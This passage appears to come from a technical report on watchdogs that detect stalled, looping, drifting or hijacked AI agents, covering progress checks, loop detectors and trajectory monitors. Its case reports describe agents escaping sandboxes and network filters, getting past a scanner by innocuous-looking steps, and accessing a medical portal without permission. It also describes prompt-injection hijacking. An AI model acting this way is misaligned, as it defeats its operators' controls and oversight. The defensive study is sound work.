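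### Rate, timing and order

Car manufacturers and their suppliers have standardized a more detailed kind of check through AUTOSAR, an industry partnership. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), developers mark important places in a program as checkpoints. Each time the program reaches one, it reports to the Watchdog Manager, which compares the reports with three sets of predefined rules.

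*Alive supervision* counts reports in a given period and is meant for work that repeats at regular intervals. Suppose a task reads a wheel sensor every 10 milliseconds. It should report about 10 times in 100 milliseconds, so the rule might accept 9 to 11 reports and reject 4 or 30.

*Deadline supervision* measures the time between two checkpoints in work that happens irregularly. For example, saving a setting might have to take between 2 and 20 milliseconds. A save that finishes too quickly is suspicious because the program may have skipped part of it. The 2019 release of the standard improved timeout detection, which matters because a check that measures the time only when the second checkpoint arrives can't detect a checkpoint that never arrives.

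*Logical supervision* checks the order of the checkpoints against the permitted transitions. If the permitted order is "read pedal", "check reading", "set throttle", then a report of "set throttle" straight after "read pedal" is an error, even if the timing is correct.

For an agent, alive supervision means counting heartbeats or completed steps per period. An agent's steps are uneven, so the limits on this count must be loose, but they can still catch a hang or a burst of calls that fail instantly. Deadline supervision means limiting the time between milestones. This suits agents better because a designer can often estimate how long a stage should take even when individual steps are unpredictable. A minimum time is useful too, since an agent that claims to have analyzed 400 files in 20 seconds has probably not read them.

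For an agent, logical supervision means checking that stages occur in a permitted order. A coding agent might go from analysis to editing, then to building and testing, and back to editing as often as necessary. It may open a pull request only after the tests pass. The harness should report these stages from events it can observe, such as the build tool's exit code, because the model's output may describe testing as finished when no test has run.

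The map can't be as detailed as it is in a car, because an agent chooses its next step as it goes, whereas a conventional program's code fixes the order of its operations. AUTOSAR warns that a few coarse checkpoints limit what the Watchdog Manager can detect, while many fine ones make it complex to configure. The manager's logical supervision also follows only one path through the map at a time, so it can't handle tasks that run concurrently. A watchdog for parallel subagents would need a separate record of stages for each subagent.

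An agent can satisfy all three sets of rules while converting the wrong repository, or the right one to the wrong version of a framework. Only a check that compares the work with the assignment would catch this. A hijacked agent is even harder to catch because it can also send false reports about itself. Gosmar and colleagues therefore let the server accept reports from other sources, such as a program that screens the agent's output. If that program marks the agent as quarantined, the agent's own reports can't reverse that status. To detect the hijacking in the first place, operators need trajectory monitors and records that the agent can't alter.

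### A health check for a code-migration agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to move 400 source files from an old web framework to a new one. The project has 1,200 tests, and its modules build separately. The agent analyzes the code, converts it, builds and repairs the result until it works, and prepares a pull request, which are much the same stages that Rodriguez describes. The watchdog examines the repository instead of questioning the agent, because the agent could easily answer "I am fine" at any stage.

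Every 10 minutes, a program outside the agent's container copies the repository and counts the converted files. A file counts if it compiles and no longer refers to the old framework. The program also runs its own copy of the tests, which the agent can't edit, and counts the ones that pass on modules built with the new framework. Counting passes on the old code would be useless, because all 1,200 tests pass before the agent starts. If the full set of tests takes 25 minutes, the program can count files at every check and run the tests once an hour.

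These counts don't rise steadily. A change to a shared login module may break several hundred tests that passed an hour earlier, and a check that demanded improvement at every reading would stop an agent in the middle of a sensible repair. It is better to compare each count with its previous best. If F(t) is the number of converted files at time t, and w is the time allowed without progress, the agent passes when

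max F(s) for s ≤ t > max F(s) for s ≤ t − w

or when the same holds for the number of tests passed. With w set to one hour, part of a run might look like this:

| Hours into run | Files converted | Tests passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 640 | Starting point for the comparison |
| 6 | 360 | 410 | Pass: more files, although a shared change broke some tests |
| 7 | 400 | 980 | Pass: new bests for both |
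| 8 | 400 | 1,040 | Pass: more tests |
| 9 | 400 | 1,040 | Fail: no new best for an hour |

An agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs the same 50 tests would soon fail the health check, because it never exceeds its earlier best. The counts also have ceilings of 400 and 1,200, so no agent can pass forever, whereas one could if the check counted completed steps. But an agent that gained one test an hour could pass for weeks, so the absolute timeout still has to end such a run.

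The watchdog can also check that the agent is doing the assigned work by listing the files the agent has changed. Changes outside the 400 files and a few build settings should trigger a closer look. At the end of each stage, a second model could compare a sample of the changes with the assignment. The watchdog can look for signs that the agent is no longer following its owner's instructions by comparing the agent's network connections with a short list of expected destinations, such as the model provider and the library download site. A connection to anywhere else deserves attention even if the counts are rising. These checks don't rule out code written merely to satisfy the tests.

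### Honest work with no visible progress

During the analysis stage, both counts in this design stay at zero, perhaps for hours. The watchdog needs other evidence for that stage, such as the number of different files the agent has opened, which doesn't rise when the agent rereads a file. Some rereading is reasonable, because the harness may have dropped earlier material from the model's context window. But once the agent has opened all 400 files, the number can't rise further, and the watchdog can require a conversion plan or a first converted file within the next hour.

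A long build presents the opposite problem, since the agent takes no steps until the build ends. The build tool may write to a log or produce intermediate files, which the watchdog can monitor. Processor use is weaker evidence because a build stuck in an endless loop also uses the processor. The duration of earlier builds is a more reliable guide to how much time to allow for an announced build. If earlier builds took 40 minutes, the watchdog might allow 60. The allowance should end when the build does, so that the agent can't sit idle for the remaining time.

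ASP handles waiting in a similar way. Tasks waiting for input, approval or another agent don't count as stalled. Gosmar and colleagues advise setting time limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. An agent can also attach a short code to its heartbeat, such as "model-call", to explain a long wait. However, the agent normally reports the state of its own tasks, so the stall rule no longer applies if it wrongly reports that it is awaiting approval. The watchdog can catch this by checking that an approval request is open.

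Progress is hardest to detect during difficult debugging. An agent may spend three hours ruling out possible causes of a failure without converting a file or passing another test. Its notes could show that it is narrowing the problem down, but a confused agent can produce new notes indefinitely, so counting them wouldn't help. A longer allowance in the repair stage would avoid stopping some agents that are making progress, but would also let stuck ones run longer. Alternatively, if an hour passes without a new best, a second model could read the latest steps and judge whether the agent has learned anything before the watchdog decides whether to stop it. This review would happen only when the counts had stalled, so it could be much more careful than one done every 10 minutes.

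## Detecting an agent that is looping

A looping agent never sets a new best, so the progress check in the migration example would catch it, but only after an hour. The harness could often detect the loop sooner from its own log. If an agent opens the same file ten times in two minutes and gets the same text each time, there is little reason to wait the full hour. Detecting loops this way is difficult because healthy agents also repeat actions, and some stuck agents never repeat one exactly.

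### A formal definition

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a definition that a program can apply to any log of tool calls. Let a_t be the call that the agent makes at step t, and o_t the result it gets back. A function κ rewrites every call in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference. The signature of step t is the pair

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

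and the step is a repeat if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i < t. Chen and colleagues call such a step a looping action. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned position (3, 0). The agent didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run, so when it repeated the search twice, it got the same position both times. Those two repeated searches were looping actions.

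The definition compares results as well as calls because a repeated call can return something new. In the runs of one small model, 29.9 per cent of repeated calls did, and a detector that compared only the calls would have wrongly counted them as looping.

Many tools print the time, a process number or a request identifier, so an exact comparison never matches two results that mean the same thing. The harness can strip out such details first, but somebody has to write the rule for each tool. Such details mattered little in Chen and colleagues' tests, where a tool might reply with just "3,0". When they also accepted results that were at least 90 per cent similar, they found only 9 per cent more loop examples. A build tool that prints a timestamp on every line would be harder to handle.

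The definition also gives the wrong result in two common situations. If an agent checks twice whether a build has finished and gets "running" both times, that counts as a looping action, even though the agent is waiting sensibly. An agent that rewords a failed search and again finds nothing is making no progress, but the definition doesn't count this as a looping action.

### Why no test can catch every endless run

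No program that reads an agent's code and log can correctly tell in every case whether the run will end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will finish, a question now known as the halting problem.

The proof that no program can solve the halting problem works by contradiction. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "finishes", and finishes if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H can't exist. The result applies to agents because an agent with a command line can start any program and wait for it to end, so a perfect test for endless agent runs would also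 solve the halting problem.

Because real computers have finite memory, endless loops can in principle be detected. A deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state, with no new input, will repeat what it did before, so a repeated state proves an endless loop. But an agent's state includes its history, which grows with each call and result. Its state after step 50 therefore differs from its state after step 40, even if it did the same thing ten times in between, so a detector that waited for an identical state would never fire.

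Summarizing the history changes this slightly, because the history can then shrink. Chen and colleagues point out that compression can produce the same context from a history in which the agent has already taken an action and one in which it hasn't. If the harness sends the model the same text as before, and the model always picks its most likely output, it will presumably choose the same action again. The harness can check for a repeated context with little computation by storing a hash of each one it sends. But the test fails if even one word of the summary changes, or if there is any randomness in the model's choices.

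Practical detectors look for evidence that an agent has stopped making progress, though they will sometimes be wrong. An operator doesn't need to answer Turing's question of whether the agent will ever stop, because an agent is faulty even if it would stop by itself after 10,000 useless steps, and one that keeps converting files for a week may be fine.

### Detectors, from cheap to expensive

**Identical steps in a row.** The harness stores the last signature and counts how many times in a row it recurs. Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, classifies an agent as stuck after four consecutive steps with the same action and result. This check takes almost no computation, but it misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls.

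**Fingerprints in a sliding window.** The harness computes a fingerprint, a short code that is the same for identical signatures, and keeps the fingerprints of the last w steps. It flags the agent when the latest one occurs at least r times among them:

#{ i : t − w < i ≤ t and x_i = x_t } ≥ r

The matching steps no longer have to be consecutive. If the agent cycles through p different steps, r occurrences of one step span (r − 1)·p + 1 steps, so the window has to be at least that long. With r = 3, a window of w = 5 steps catches cycles of one or two steps, and a window of w = 20 catches cycles of up to nine.

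A longer window also contains more legitimate repetition. Suppose an agent tries three different fixes for a bug, runs the same test after each one, and all three fail. The test prints "1 failed" three times, and the rule flags an agent that is debugging normally. A designer can prevent this by adding a fingerprint of the source files to the signature. The three test runs then have different signatures because the code differs. If the agent makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again, the fingerprint returns to an earlier value and the steps still match.

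Agents that operate a computer through its screen need a looser comparison, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same point. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) compares each new action with the last five and flags it if it matches two of them. Clicks match if they are of the same type and land within 80 coordinate units of each other. Typed text and keystrokes must match exactly, while any two scrolls or any two waits match.

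**Repeating patterns.** To catch alternation, the harness checks whether the latest steps consist of a short pattern that occurs twice in succession. For a pattern of length p, this means

x_{t−j} = x_{t−j−p} for j = 0, 1, …, p − 1

Lee and Choi look for repeating patterns two to four steps long over at least the last eight actions. The pattern should contain at least two different steps. Otherwise, four identical steps count as a pattern of length two, and the rule duplicates the simpler one for identical steps. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss longer or irregular cycles.

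**Tokens per unit of progress.** This rule compares the tokens an agent uses with the progress it makes. If the migration agent has converted 200 files with 10 million tokens, it has averaged 50,000 per file. A designer might flag it when it has used 500,000 tokens, ten times that average, since the last newly converted file or newly passed test. The rule can catch any loop that uses tokens, even if the steps vary. But it is slow, and it needs a measure of progress, which an agent doing open-ended research may not have.

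A second model can recognize when two differently worded attempts amount to the same thing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used one this way. The tested models could submit up to 999 answers to a problem, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. In one condition they weren't told whether an answer was right, so a model could have kept resubmitting the same one until the budget ran out. To prevent this, a "repetition guard" ended the run when a separate model judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent in meaning.

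This guard checks submitted answers but not tool calls, so if a model looped through its tools without submitting anything, only the token budget would end the run. To use the idea in a watchdog, a designer has to decide what counts as an attempt, such as a proposed fix together with the test that follows it.

Lee and Choi use a model more sparingly, to confirm what the lightweight rules have flagged. The model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, and decides whether the action would continue a loop without progress. The prompt leaves out the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer. If the model finds no loop, the agent carries on as planned.

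Having a model judge only the steps that simple rules flag saves a lot of computing. Suppose a run has 2,000 steps and the model reads 5,000 tokens to judge each one. Judging every step would take 10 million tokens. If the rules flag 2 per cent of steps, the model judges 40 steps and reads 200,000 tokens.

However, the confirming model does not fix an oversensitive rule. Lee and Choi tested different thresholds on a small model that completed 32.8 per cent of its tasks without their method. It completed 34.8 per cent when the rule required three similar actions, but only 33.0 per cent when it required two. Thresholds of four and five did about as well as three. They suggest that a threshold of two interrupts legitimate repetition, which would mean that the confirmation step let many false alarms through, possibly because the same model runs the agent and confirms the alarms. The differences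 are small compared with the variation between trials, so this is only moderate evidence for a threshold of at least three.

### Six rules on one trace

In the following trace, a hypothetical coding agent alternates between two files, waits for a build, then searches for the same thing in different words.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open settings.py | Contents of settings.py |
| 2 | Open login.py | Contents of login.py |
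| 3 | Open settings.py | Same as step 1 |
| 4 | Open login.py | Same as step 2 |
| 5 | Start the build | "started" |
| 6–9 | Get build status, four times | "running" each time |
| 10 | Get build status | "finished" |
| 11 | Search for "login error" | No results |
| 12 | Search for "error during login" | No results |
| 13 | Search for "sign-in failure" | No results |

Suppose that each step uses 5,000 tokens, that a finished build or a newly passed test counts as progress, and that the second model answers its question correctly.

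| Rule | Alternation, steps 1–4 | Waiting for the build, steps 6–9 | Reworded search, steps 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step identical to an earlier one | Catches it at step 3 | Wrongly flags step 7 | Misses it |
| Four identical steps in a row | Misses it | Wrongly flags step 9 | Misses it |
| Three matching fingerprints within five steps | Misses it, but would catch a fifth alternating step | Wrongly flags step 8 | Misses it |
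| A pattern of two to four steps, not all the same, twice in succession | Catches it at step 4 | Correctly ignores it | Misses it |
| 60,000 tokens without progress | Misses it, but would catch it at step 12 if it continued | Correctly ignores it | Misses it, but would catch it at step 22 if it continued |
| A second model asked whether the last three attempts are equivalent | Misses it | Wrongly flags step 8 | Catches it at step 13 |

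No rule gets all three right. The token rule doesn't flag the build, but it would have if the build had still been running at step 12, because the agent would by then have used 60,000 tokens without progress.

Waiting for the build sets off false alarms in four of the six rules, and it's also the easiest case to fix. The harness can offer a single call that returns only when the build ends, so the agent has no reason to poll. A timeout on that call handles a build that hangs. If the agent has to poll, the designer can exempt the status tool from the repetition rules and give the build a time limit instead. Adding the elapsed time to each reply would also stop the false alarms, but then the rules would never detect a stuck build.

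The reworded search is harder to detect. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that flagging several calls to the same tool that return the same result, whatever the arguments, would be a poor guide. They looked for several kinds of repetition in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its full history available. For each kind, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of failure in runs that contain it divided by the odds in runs that don't. A value above 1 means that failure is more common in runs with that kind of repetition.

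| Kind of repetition | Share of runs that contain it | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Arguments that switch from A to B and back to A | 3.3% | 3.10 |
| Same tool with different arguments, where the result is identical or the change is small | 75.7% | 0.68 |

Near-duplicate calls occurred in three quarters of the runs, and more often in the successful ones, so trying variations is apparently a normal way to solve these tasks. Switching back and forth had the strongest link with failure, but that figure is based on only about 30 runs. Repeated calls that returned something new were linked with failure at least as strongly as exact loops were, so a new result doesn't guarantee that a run is going well.

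A reasonable detector would therefore combine the rules. The harness would run the fingerprint and pattern rules at every step, exempting status calls, and have a second model check anything they flag. It would also call that model when the agent has used too many tokens without progress, so that a reworded search would eventually be checked too. The model should receive the task and the recent steps and judge whether the agent is stuck. If it judged only whether the attempts were alike, it would also flag sensible waiting.

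### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues measured loops mainly on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through a series of tool calls. Each run had at most 30 rounds. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3 per cent with a harness that summarized older history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 per cent with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

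An agent that loses the record of a completed call often repeats it. Researchers reconstructed 300 agent histories up to the agent's next action, then deleted the record of the latest completed call from a copy of each. The agent repeated that call in 48.8 per cent of samples without the record and 3.3 per cent with it.

Missing records explain only some of the loops. In 25.2 per cent of the summarized runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Even when summaries included an explicit list of past actions, loop rates were between 52.0 and 62.7 per cent. A designer can't assume that an agent will avoid a step because the harness has listed it as done.

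Loops also became more common as runs went on. In the summarized runs, looping actions made up 22.3 per cent of steps 5 to 9 and 42.8 per cent of steps 15 to 19. With the full history, they made up 6.8 and 13.9 per cent. Part of the increase may be because easy tasks end early and leave the hard ones, but the trend is worrying for agents that run for hours.

Across six Qwen and Gemini models working with summarized history, an average of 59.5 per cent of looping runs failed, against 33.4 per cent of the others. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 47.6 against 11.7 per cent. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because a hard task leads to a longer run, which has more chances to loop and is more likely to fail anyway. About 40 per cent of looping runs succeeded, which may be the more useful figure for a watchdog, since stopping an agent at its first repeated step would have ended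 all of those runs.

The rates probably won't carry over to long-running agents. Chen and colleagues summarized history once it reached 4,096 tokens for the Qwen models and 1,400 for Gemini, whereas McFadyen and colleagues did so at 130,000. An agent with the higher limit loses its records less often, but it also takes many more steps. Loops do occur outside CodeGym. The untrained model looped 22.4 per cent of the time on 830 web-research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, run in the benchmark's own harness.

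### Blocking, warning and retraining

A harness that can recognize a repeated call could refuse to run it. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that instead returns the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls that ran, the loop rate fell from 57.3 to 5.7 per cent. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker. The number of steps and the success rate hardly changed. Token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task, because the model still had to write out every call that the blocker refused.

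A blocker that refuses repeated calls can hide a loop from the watchdog. If the log contains only the calls that ran, it won't show that the agent keeps making the same request, so the detector has to count refused calls too. A blocker also acts before the result of a call is known, so it will refuse calls that would have returned something new. For example, an agent polling a build would keep getting the old reply, "running", after the build had finished.

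A gentler option is to nudge the agent with a message saying that it is repeating itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) gives a general reason to send reminders during a run. Initial instructions lose influence in long sessions, so Bui's coding agent, OpenDev, inserts guidance at the point of decision. The evidence on whether nudges stop loops is mixed.

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has the best result. Its agent uses an open model with 30 billion parameters to run a 16-step genetics analysis. When the agent repeats a tool call exactly, the harness sends a message telling it to stop using tools and write its summary of the step. The harness sent this message 14 times in six sessions, which ended 12 of the loops. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its cap of 200 tool calls.

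Steps sometimes failed even after the nudge ended a loop. Of the 12 steps where it did so, eight then completed successfully and four failed. Three of the failures were in a single step of the analysis, where the nudge ended every loop but the step still failed every time.

Chen and colleagues had less success with a reminder that their harness sent whenever a stuck detector fired. With the reminder, runs averaged 14.85 steps instead of 15.00, and the success rate was slightly lower, at 23.7 per cent instead of 25.1. The loop rate is not very informative here, because a run presumably already counts as looping by the time the reminder arrives. Lee and Choi's agent repeated the exact same action 61.5 per cent of the time after a written warning about a loop.

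The type of request may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues nudge the agent to do one specific thing that it can always do, and they attribute the loops to the model's failure to recognize that it has finished. With the other two warnings, a stuck agent has to work out what to do instead. Lee and Choi therefore have the harness filter the model's options. Once the model confirms a loop, it generates four possible next actions, the harness discards any that match the loop, and the model chooses from the rest. This raised success from 32.8 to 34.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in their threshold tests, but it depends on the model producing at least one useful alternative.

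When Chen and colleagues stopped every run in which the stuck detector fired, they saved about 13 per cent of the steps, but the success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 per cent. That result comes from one set of 300 tasks, and chance could account for much of the drop. Still, some agents get out of a loop by themselves, and ending the run prevents that.

Chen and colleagues train the model to break out of loops. They search its past runs for looping actions, pair each one with the first later action that broke the loop, and train the model to favor the loop-breaking action given the same history. This needs no human labels and no record of whether the task succeeded. With 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and its runs shrank from 15.00 to 4.67 steps. Its success rate barely changed, at 25.9 per cent, while that of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7 to 44.8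 per cent.

Part of the improvement comes from the trained model answering sooner. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model declared the task finished 24.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent before training. This seems to have done little harm, since it was right as often as the untrained model on the tasks it answered early. But only someone who can retrain the model can use the method. Qwen3-32B also still looped in 12.9 per cent of runs after training, so its operator would still need a detector.

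### Loops between agents

Two agents can loop together even when neither loops on its own. Suppose a customer's agent thanks a supplier's agent for confirming an order and invites further questions. The supplier's agent replies that it has none and offers further help, which the customer's agent acknowledges. Each message starts a short new run that ends normally, so a turn cap resets each time. The wording varies, so fingerprints don't match. A separate watchdog on each agent would record regular heartbeats and a series of successful runs.

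Such loops can be built into the code. IAL-Scan found conversations between agents with no cap on turns. A detector has to look at the whole exchange. It could count the messages since something outside the conversation last changed, such as a file or an order's status. After 20 messages without a change, a second model could read them and decide whether the agents still have anything to settle. The repetition guard's check for three equivalent contributions in a row would suit this case well.

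A hop count gives a firmer limit. Internet packets carry a number that each router lowers by one. A router discards the packet when the number reaches zero, so a packet can't circulate forever. Agents' messages could carry a similar number. If a message arrives with 12 hops left, the reply goes out with 11, and at zero the harness delivers the message but doesn't let the agent answer. The harness has to set the number, because a model could leave it out. An agent could still escape the limit by opening a new conversation, so agents also need a shared budget.

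Agents can also loop without exchanging messages. Suppose one agent formats a file with tabs and another formats it with spaces. Each reformats the file whenever it returns to it, perhaps after hours of other work, so a window of 20 steps would miss the repetition. The file's history shows the loop, because the contents keep returning to an earlier version. Git already identifies file contents by a hash, so checking for this takes very little compute. Developers sometimes restore an old version on purpose, so a single return shouldn't raise an alarm, but a third return probably should.

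When the agents belong to different organizations, neither operator can see both logs or stop both agents. Either operator can still end the exchange by stopping its own agent from replying. Each operator therefore needs to cap the number of replies its agent sends to the same correspondent while the work remains unchanged.

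## Detecting an agent that is off course or hijacked

An agent can pass every loop detector and progress check while working on the wrong thing. To detect this, a watchdog has to compare the agent's actions with what its owner asked for.

### Drift, overreach and hijacking

An agent drifts when it gradually loses track of its assigned goal over a long run, or replaces it with another, without an outsider causing the change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A drifting migration agent might notice inconsistent formatting in a file, write a tool to fix it everywhere, and still be improving the tool six hours later. Its log would show the subject changing gradually, with each step following sensibly from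 the one before.

An agent overreaches when it still pursues its assigned goal but uses means its owner has forbidden. For example, OpenAI told a model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that should have kept it off the internet, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Overreach often leaves a record of an obstacle or refusal, followed by attempts to get the same result another way.

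In hijacking, an outsider supplies the agent's goal, usually through planted instructions. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of labelled agent runs for testing detectors, attributes agents' vulnerability to this to the lack of a hard boundary between data and instructions in language models. The log of a successful attack typically shows ordinary steps until the agent receives a poisoned tool result, after which its steps serve the attacker. If a detector can find the poisoned result, the operator knows which source to distrust and how much work to undo.

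The categories overlap. In the GitHub case, the model followed text it had read instead of its owner's instructions, much like a hijacked agent, but nobody had planted the text as an attack.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

A gate that checks each tool call on its own can miss all of these faults. For example, suppose an agent that tests billing software is allowed to read customer records, compress files and upload test reports to a storage service. If the agent is hijacked, it could read the customer records, compress them and upload the archive as a test report without exceeding its permissions in any call.

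A gate that checks each action separately misses drift because each step is close to the previous one. It can also miss overreach, since an action may be forbidden only because of an instruction given ten hours earlier. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. The model then got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a safety check must also consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

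Several methods look at more than one action, or at the agent's behavior as a whole.

| Method | What it reads | When it raises an alarm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the task | The original request and the latest actions | Too few of those actions serve the request | A few harmful steps among many useful ones |
| Trajectory monitor | The history of the run, sometimes including the model's reasoning | The history shows a turn to another goal or a way around a restriction | Harm that is complete before the review; events outside this run |
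| Carried-over risk score | Evidence of attack from each task in a series | The score reaches a threshold | Attacks that leave no evidence the system recognizes |
| Canary token | A model's response to a text and a fresh random string | The response shows that the model obeyed the text | Planted text that has no effect during the test; drift and overreach |
| Behavioral baseline | Counts of tool calls, failures, destinations and costs | The counts are far from those of healthy runs | Harm done with the usual tools in the usual amounts |

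### Comparing recent actions with the task

For this comparison, the harness saves the original request and its restrictions word for word, where the agent can't edit them. Every 20 steps, for example, it sends the saved text and the last 20 actions to a second model, which marks whether each action serves the request. The watchdog raises an alarm if fewer than half the actions in each of two consecutive batches serve the request. With these illustrative numbers, an abrupt change of subject would trigger the alarm after 30 to 50 steps, but a detour of a dozen steps to install a missing library would not trigger it.

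The harness has to compare the agent's work with the original request because the agent's plan drifts along with the agent. If the current plan reads "improve the formatting tool", six hours of work on the tool would look on task. If the user changes the request during the run, the harness should add the change to the saved request, but only if it came through the user's own channel. Otherwise a planted message could change the standard that the watchdog uses.

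The majority rule suits drift better than hijacking or overreach. A hijacked agent that spends two steps out of 20 copying passwords still serves the request in the other 18, and an agent that overreaches may serve it in every step. The second model should therefore also check each action against the restrictions and raise an alarm after one clear violation.

### Monitors that read the whole run

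OpenAI built a trajectory monitor after pausing access to one of its own models. The model could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, including the GitHub submission. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to keep track of its instructions.

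The monitor watches the run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can resume it if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of replays, and it notes that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way again. The severity ratings are open to question. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. OpenAI made the first version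 of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently common enough to matter.

OpenAI also monitors agents that customers build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. A harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Automatic stopping also works only for requests that preserve the conversation's context in certain ways. Requests through the Chat Completions interface get no such monitoring, so operators need to check which of their agents are covered.

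OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needs of the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### An alert that did not stop the run

In September 2026, OpenAI's training monitor reportedly detected an agent that had reached the internet, but the run continued for hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training task in which the agent had to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that OpenAI credits the detection to a second model that oversees training.

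DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives a timeline based on OpenAI's report. The agent received an outside reply at 09:50 on 20 September. The monitor issued a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. The detection delay, measured until the agent could no longer act, was 2 hours and 44 minutes, of which the monitor accounted for only 12 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically, and Business Standard reports that its failure to do so caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central shutdown system to which monitors can send termination requests.

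One success is also weak evidence of how often the monitor works. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and that the monitor had not flagged every case at the expected severity. Some alerts were also misread as failed attempts to get out because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was seeking, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. An alert should therefore state what left the environment, whether or not the agent gained anything from it.

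Mediafax also describes an agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later, during a review of its models' activity.

### A small detector trained on hijacked runs

A trajectory monitor can be a small neural network instead of a large language model. The one presented in *DriftNet* (2026) has fewer than two million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of guards built on language models. It reads only the log of tool calls and produces a verdict on the whole run and a label for every step. The labels show where planted instructions entered, which steps the attacker controlled and which planted instructions the agent resisted.

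DriftNet's F1 score for whole runs was 0.983. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Neither precision nor recall can exceed 1, so an F1 score of 0.983 means that each was at least 0.983 / (2 − 0.983), or about 96.7 per cent. DriftNet identified the exact entry points in 98.7 per cent of the attacked runs.

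DriftNet raised no alarm on 218 attacks that the agent had resisted. An agent that reads planted instructions and ignores them is healthy, but a detector that only searched for suspicious text would stop it. With 218 cases, the true false-alarm rate on such runs could still be as high as about 1.4 per cent. DriftNet also raised false alarms on 2.9 per cent of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks.

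These are the best published rates for the methods here, but they apply only to planted instructions. A run that drifts by itself has no entry point to find. DriftNet also learns from labelled examples, so it may do worse on attacks unlike those it has seen. Good labels are also hard to produce. *AgentDrift* includes a manual audit of 1,200 runs and reports that a language model was unreliable at verifying the security labels. Checking labels differs from monitoring a live run, but the result is a reason to test a language-model judge before trusting it.

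### Risk that carries over between tasks

Some agents work through a long series of tasks under a single goal. They find work in issue trackers and inboxes, complete it, save notes and look for more. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that safeguards usually start afresh with each task, while an attacker can keep trying or spread an attack over several tasks. If each task carries an independent chance ε of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in N tasks is

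1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at 5 per cent, this probability exceeds one half after 14 tasks. Assuming independence may exaggerate the growth, however. In one of their tests, the success rate of attacks on an agent with ordinary safeguards rose from 2.9 per cent in 5-task runs to 6.2 per cent in 10-task runs, but was the same in 20-task runs as in 10-task runs.

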